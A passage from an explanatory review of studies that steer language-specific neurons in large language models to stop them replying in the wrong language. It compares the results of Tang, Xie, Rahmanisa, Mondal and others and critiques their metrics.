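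Weakening the unwanted language may work better than strengthening the intended one. Deng and colleagues tried a version of SASFT that raised the features for Arabic and Thai, the languages of the prompts. This usually reduced switching, but lowering the unwanted language's features worked better in every comparison. That makes sense if confusion begins with a burst of activity in the unwanted language's features, though the comparisons cover only Arabic and Thai prompts.

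### Strengthening the user's language

Tang and colleagues had reported much better results from strengthening the neurons for the intended language. When they asked LLaMA-2 70B questions in six languages, it often replied in a different language from the question. They then raised the activations of the neurons for the question's language to their average in that language and repeated the questions. The quality scores are again GPT-4's ratings.

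| Language | Replies in the right language | Quality score |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 87% → 99% | 4.30 → 4.57 |
| French | 73% → 90% | 4.19 → 4.35 |
| Spanish | 81% → 93% | 3.51 → 4.02 |
| Vietnamese | 60% → 97% | 3.70 → 3.57 |
| Indonesian | 40% → 99% | 4.16 → 4.28 |
| Japanese | 79% → 100% | 2.86 → 2.91 |

The effect on language is striking, especially in Indonesian. The gains in quality scores are less impressive than the "remarkable improvement" Tang and colleagues describe. Switching off random neurons had changed these scores by up to 0.26, and only Spanish clearly improved by more than that.

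They also printed one answer to a Spanish question about managing time, for which they switched off the Spanish neurons and activated the Chinese ones. They call the answer fluent Chinese, and most of it is, but it opens with "Time管理", where the first word is English. The intervention changed the language but also produced a word-level error.

Xie and colleagues then tested activation in conditions closer to everyday use. They gave four models trained to follow instructions English prompts that named the language of the reply. The tasks were answering questions and summarising news in Japanese, Chinese, Spanish, French, Hindi and Indonesian. The researchers report that activating the neurons reduced wrong-language output by only 0.83% on average.

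The plain average of the 48 results in their own table is somewhat larger, a reduction in wrong-language replies of 2.5 percentage points, with 4.5 on question answering and 0.5 on summaries. Most of this comes from BLOOMZ 7B in Japanese, where wrong-language replies fell from 72% to 25% on questions and from 85% to 46% on summaries. Without those two results, the average reduction is 0.8 points. In Indonesian summaries, the same model's wrong-language replies rose from 13% to 34%.

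### Why did activation work for one group and not the other?

In Xie and colleagues' tests, some models had little room to improve. Llama-3-8B answered in the wrong language at most 1% of the time in Spanish, French, Hindi and Indonesian. By contrast, the smaller Llama-2 chat model wrote every Japanese summary in the wrong language. Activating the language-specific neurons reduced that only to 98%, because Japanese tokens seldom gained enough probability to become the most likely choice.

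Another important difference is that Tang and colleagues asked in the target language without naming it, while Xie and colleagues named it in English. In *Unveiling the Influence of Amplifying Language-Specific Neurons*, Rahmanisa, Andrylie and colleagues (2025) directly tested the effect of naming the language. They had six models translate from English, with prompts that either named the target language or just said "the target language". They set each LAPE neuron to the highest average activation it had reached on any sentence in that language. The table shows BLEU scores for Qwen2.5 7B before and after this change.

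| Translation into | Language not named | Language named |
|---|---|---|
| Turkish | 0.7 → 26.0 | 23.6 → 28.3 |
| Indonesian | 1.1 → 25.0 | 21.3 → 23.4 |
| Portuguese | 1.3 → 25.3 | 36.5 → 35.5 |
| French | 13.8 → 28.2 | 27.2 → 27.1 |
| Thai | 0.8 → 7.7 | 8.1 → 7.7 |

Activating the neurons improves translation greatly when the prompt doesn't name the target language, but it adds little and sometimes makes the translation worse when the prompt does. Activation seems to give the model much the same information as naming the language, which agrees with what Kojima and colleagues found in LLaMA-2. It works less well in some models. In Gemma 2 9B, it raised the Indonesian score only from 0.3 to 0.5 when the prompt didn't name the language.

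This probably explains much of the disagreement, but not all of it. Tang and colleagues also used a much larger model and chose neurons with LAPE, whereas Xie and colleagues used average precision. Xie and colleagues preferred average precision after a trial on summaries with the smaller Llama-2 model, where it corrected the language of 1.6% of the Japanese replies and LAPE corrected 0.1%. Both methods had so little effect that the trial is weak evidence that LAPE would fail elsewhere. Instruction tuning may matter too, but no experiment has varied it on its own.

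Rahmanisa and colleagues also report that activation steers the models successfully in more than 90% of cases on average. This seems to contradict Xie and colleagues, but the 90% figure doesn't show how often a model's reply would change language. The measure used, the Language Steering Shift, counts a success whenever the answer in the new language gains probability relative to the answer in the old one. A rise from one in a million to one in a thousand would count if the old answer's probability stayed the same. The translation scores are better evidence that replies did change language, at least in some models and when the prompt left the language open.

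### Do the usual English neurons cause English replies?

If language-specific neurons, as usually selected, caused wrong-language replies, switching off the English ones should reduce unwanted English. In a similar test, Xie and colleagues excluded the neurons that each target language shared with English, activated the rest and set the English neurons to zero. In most cases, this increased wrong-language output. Because they changed several things at once, we can't attribute the increase to the English neurons alone.

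Rahmanisa and colleagues' results suggest that zeroing English neurons can favor English instead of suppressing it. When they set the English LAPE neurons to zero on Indonesian text, the English answer became more likely relative to the Indonesian one in 84% of cases in the smallest Qwen2.5, and in 99–100% in the small SeaLLMs and Gemma models. When they set the neurons to their 10th percentile instead, this happened in only 5–34% of cases.

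This probably happens because these models' activation functions give inactive neurons a slightly negative value. English neurons are mostly inactive on Indonesian text, so setting them to zero raises their values a little. If all the text before a confusion point is in the user's language, zeroing the English neurons could make the model slightly more likely to switch to English.

Zeroing the 100 neurons that Nie and colleagues selected had the opposite effect and greatly reduced English output. They chose neurons that were promoting the wrong token when the confusion occurred. This makes it doubtful that the usual English neurons cause the confusion, although no study has yet directly compared the two sets in one model.

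### Do these interventions make the answers better?

A reply in the right language can still be wrong. Mondal and colleagues tested whether language-specific neurons could improve the answers themselves. They set the neurons for the test language to typical or high values, as well as the low values described earlier.

On an inference task, setting Llama's LAPE neurons to their average lowered the score by 1.0 point in Vietnamese and raised it by 0.2 in Hindi and 0.4 in Urdu. On question answering in Chinese, the share of exactly correct answers fell from 56% to 10%. The score for partial word overlap fell much less, from 77.5 to 62.8, so many answers may have kept the right content but gained or lost a few words. Fine-tuning only the language-specific neurons didn't help either, and gave about the same results as fine-tuning random ones.

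Mondal and colleagues conclude that these neurons also carry information about the task, and that overwriting them destroys it. Xie and colleagues similarly found that activating language-specific neurons changed the content of more than 90% of replies, often without changing their language. This is limited evidence that the neurons carry task information, because any small disturbance early in a reply can change the later wording.

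Gurgurov and colleagues later reported more positive results. Activating the target language's neurons typically improved translation, reading comprehension, inference and question answering. They added to each neuron's activation, which preserves the differences between tokens, whereas Mondal and colleagues overwrote it. But activating almost any language's neurons improved results in Hindi and Urdu, which suggests that some of the benefit doesn't depend on which language's neurons are activated.

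Rahmanisa and colleagues overwrote the activations and still found slight gains on some tasks. Across six models and three tests of knowledge and reasoning, amplifying a language's own neurons changed average accuracy in that language by between −0.8 and +1.3 points. A few languages gained much more, up to 10%. Amplifying another language's neurons usually lowered accuracy, with average losses of up to 7.2 points.

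These averages are close to the gains of less than one point that Mondal and colleagues call very modest. The two groups disagree more about whether the effect is worthwhile than about its size.
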